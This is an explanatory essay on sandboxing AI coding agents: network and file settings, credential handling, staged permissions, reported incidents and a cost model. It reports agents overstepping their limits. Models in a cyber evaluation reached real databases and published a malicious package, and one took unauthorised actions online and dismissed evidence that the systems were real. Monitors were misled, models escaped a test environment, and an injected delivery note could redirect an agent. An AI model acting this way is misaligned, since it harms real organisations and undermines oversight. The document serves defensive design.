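A strong boundary gives little protection if the settings still allow the code broad access. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran an agent called OpenClaw inside gVisor and had it take a screenshot of a web page. The chat page could not display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a public image-hosting site and replied with a link. The picture showed gVisor's own website, so no harm came of it, but a private document could have left by the same route. gVisor kept the agent away from the host's kernel throughout, but the network was open, so the upload went through as ordinary traffic.

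The safest setting is no network access. If the code needs one website, a list of permitted addresses may be too crude, because an attacker's service can share an address with a legitimate one, as Wang and Zheng note. Sandlock can also restrict the site, the page and the type of request, for instance allowing downloads but not uploads. For encrypted traffic, this requires the sandboxed program to trust a certificate that lets Sandlock read the requests. Even a download request can carry some data out in its URL, so the permitted site still has to be trustworthy.

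Mounted files are the host's files that a sandbox makes visible to the code. gVisor has a command for quick tests that, by default, lets the code read the host's entire file system. If the network is also open, a program could send out any file it can read. A developer should mount only the files the task needs, and make them read-only where possible. Sandlock can hold a program's changes in a separate copy until someone accepts or discards them.

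Passwords and API keys can stay outside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* describes a system in which the microVM contains only a placeholder. When the code contacts an approved site, a program on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key, and removes the key from any reply that contains it. The code can use the key at that site but can't take it elsewhere. It could still misuse the account in any way the key allows.

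Time and memory limits also need to be set separately. gVisor leaves memory limits to the host, so a program that tries to list 735 billion strings could use up the machine's memory if nobody has set one. Sandlock tracks memory use itself. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for accidents but recommend the kernel's own limits against deliberate attacks.

A developer also has to decide how long to keep a sandbox. Keeping it between calls avoids reloading the data, but a bad program can leave behind a changed file or a malicious package that affects the next one. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a service from Alibaba that gives each session its own virtual machine and destroys it when the session ends. For a coding model, a sensible compromise is to keep the sandbox for all attempts at one subtask and then discard it.

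### A configuration for the order file

Suppose the coding model needs the order file and one package that isn't installed. A single sandbox with both the file and a connection to the package source would work, but a malicious package could then read the orders and try to send them out.

Wang and Zheng explain the general problem. Prompt injection becomes dangerous when the same context has private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. One sandbox can't fix this if the task needs all three. They suggest dividing the task into stages with different permissions, which might look like this for the order file:

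| Setting | Installing the package | Running the program |
|---|---|---|
| Files it can read | None of the user's | The order file and the installed package |
| Files it can change | The package folder | An empty output folder |
| Network | Downloads from one package source | None |
| Credentials | None | None |
| Limits | 2 minutes, 1 GB of memory | 30 seconds, 1 GB of memory |
| Afterwards | Keep the package folder, read-only | Keep the result and discard everything else |

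If the package is malicious, it can run its own code during installation, but there are no orders to steal at that stage. When the program later imports the package, the malicious code can read the orders and could change the median, but it has no network access.

If the coding model then needs another package, the harness runs the first stage again. The harness should accept only package names from an approved list, because otherwise a program that has read the orders could hide data in an invented name.

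On a developer's own computer, process limits or a container would probably be enough. A company that runs code for many customers on one machine is at greater risk from a kernel bug and would be better off with gVisor or microVMs. In either case, the harness should test the settings before it runs any generated code, by trying to open a website and a forbidden file and checking that both attempts fail.

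### When the settings are wrong

If nobody makes that test, a model can get into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this happened in six of 141,006 runs reviewed. Anthropic had asked Claude models to break into a fictional organisation's computers, in environments built by an outside company. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious incident, the models obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems.

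*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident that the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic believes none of the four would have happened if the environments had been closed to the internet as intended.

The models' behaviour also contributed. Anthropic first treated the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had seemed to think the real systems were part of the exercise. It later concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of one transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

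Anthropic also tested which other defences would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. New monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. This is a good reason to hide an agent's explanations from the classifier that judges its actions, as Claude Code does.

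Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to block the internet by default, keep API keys outside the sandbox, verify the configuration before every evaluation and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should also give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

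Anthropic checked recent evaluations that used its own sandbox software and found no model that had broken through the boundary. It did find models that had used various misconfigurations, though none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. At Anthropic, the settings seem to have failed more often than the boundary. But OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

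Composio, a company whose service connects AI agents to users' accounts on sites such as GitHub and Gmail, had a different kind of failure in May 2026. The service stores credentials for those accounts. In its public bulletin, Composio (2026) reports that an attacker ran code inside the sandbox where its tools run. The attacker obtained the credentials for 5,001 GitHub connections and a few dozen others, about 0.3% of all active connections. They also probably had access to a temporary store containing 5,241 of customers' API keys for Composio itself. According to the security company Material Security, the attacker reached stored credentials from the sandbox.

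A stronger sandbox boundary might not have helped, because the damage came from what the code could reach from inside it. Composio revoked the affected connections, deleted all its older API keys and began hiding access tokens that customers could previously look up. It also planned to let customers hold their own encryption keys, which would leave less for an attacker to find in one place.

### Harm that isolation allows

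Even a perfectly configured sandbox lets the code do anything its settings permit. If an agent like Replit's has to change a live database, the sandbox can't distinguish a correct update from a disastrous one. gVisor's developers similarly think that sandboxing a trusted database may bring little benefit, because the valuable data is already inside the sandbox.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a cybersecurity test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the actions did not result from a failed boundary or a wrong setting. Only closer supervision, narrower permissions or a better-behaved model could have prevented them.

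Isolation doesn't make a result correct either. A program that mistakenly includes cancelled orders computes the same wrong median in a microVM as on a laptop.

The program's output also leaves the sandbox, and a model then reads it. Suppose a customer's delivery note in the order file contains an instruction to email the whole file to an outside address. The coding model's program prints a few rows to check the format, and the instruction enters the coding model's context. That model has no access to email, but if it repeats the note in its reply, the reasoning model may have both access to the user's email account and a reason to trust the reply. Piao and colleagues state that AgentBay's customers are responsible for preventing this kind of attack, since Alibaba secures only the sandbox.

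A split design can reduce this risk by limiting what the coding model may send back. If the harness accepts only a single number for the median, the reply can't contain an instruction. The schemas in CodeDelegator could impose some of these limits. Passing back a free-text summary or the full trace removes the protection. Developers face a trade-off, because the warnings and failure reports that help the reasoning model catch silent errors need some free text.

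### What the two sides still disagree about

Several points are largely settled. The makers of smolagents and Agno recommend isolating untrusted code, and Anthropic calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers. Simple arithmetic on numbers that the harness supplies doesn't need a virtual machine.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about developers who run agents on their own computers, with real files, an open network and working credentials. It turns on how often approval prompts and classifiers miss something serious. Let *p*<sub>d</sub> be the chance that a program does serious harm when it runs directly with the usual checks, and *p*<sub>i</sub> the chance when it runs in a sandbox with the same checks. The earlier condition for using isolation, *pL* > *c*, then becomes

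(*p*<sub>d</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>)*L* > *c*,

where *L* is the typical loss and *c* is the cost of isolation per program.

Nobody seems to have published both probabilities for the same kind of work. Anthropic's review found about one harmful run in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to ordinary programming because the models were instructed to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic also didn't report how many of the runs had an open connection, and the review had no matching group of runs in environments known to be closed.

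To reliably detect a fall in the incident rate from 1 in 10,000 programs to 1 in 100,000, researchers would need to compare two groups of somewhat more than 100,000 programs each. They could expect about ten incidents in one group and one in the other. A company with 1,000 developers, each with an agent that runs 100 programs a day, would run enough for both groups in less than three days. Smaller studies can easily mislead, because even 30,000 programs without an incident would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000.

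Companies could estimate *p*<sub>d</sub> without exposing anyone's files. Few would want to remove isolation from half their developers to count the damage, but they could run every program in a sandbox and record each attempt to reach a file or website outside it. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote the code could judge which attempts would have done harm, and whether an approval prompt or classifier would have stopped them. The records should also count tasks that failed because of the sandbox, since those failures make up much of *c*.

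The records should also give the cause of any harm that occurs despite the sandbox. If code broke out of the sandbox, that would be a reason to choose microVMs or gVisor over containers. If the sandbox was misconfigured, that would be a reason to run automatic tests before each run. If most of the harm comes from permissions the task needed, companies would gain more from better approval prompts and classifiers than from a stronger sandbox.
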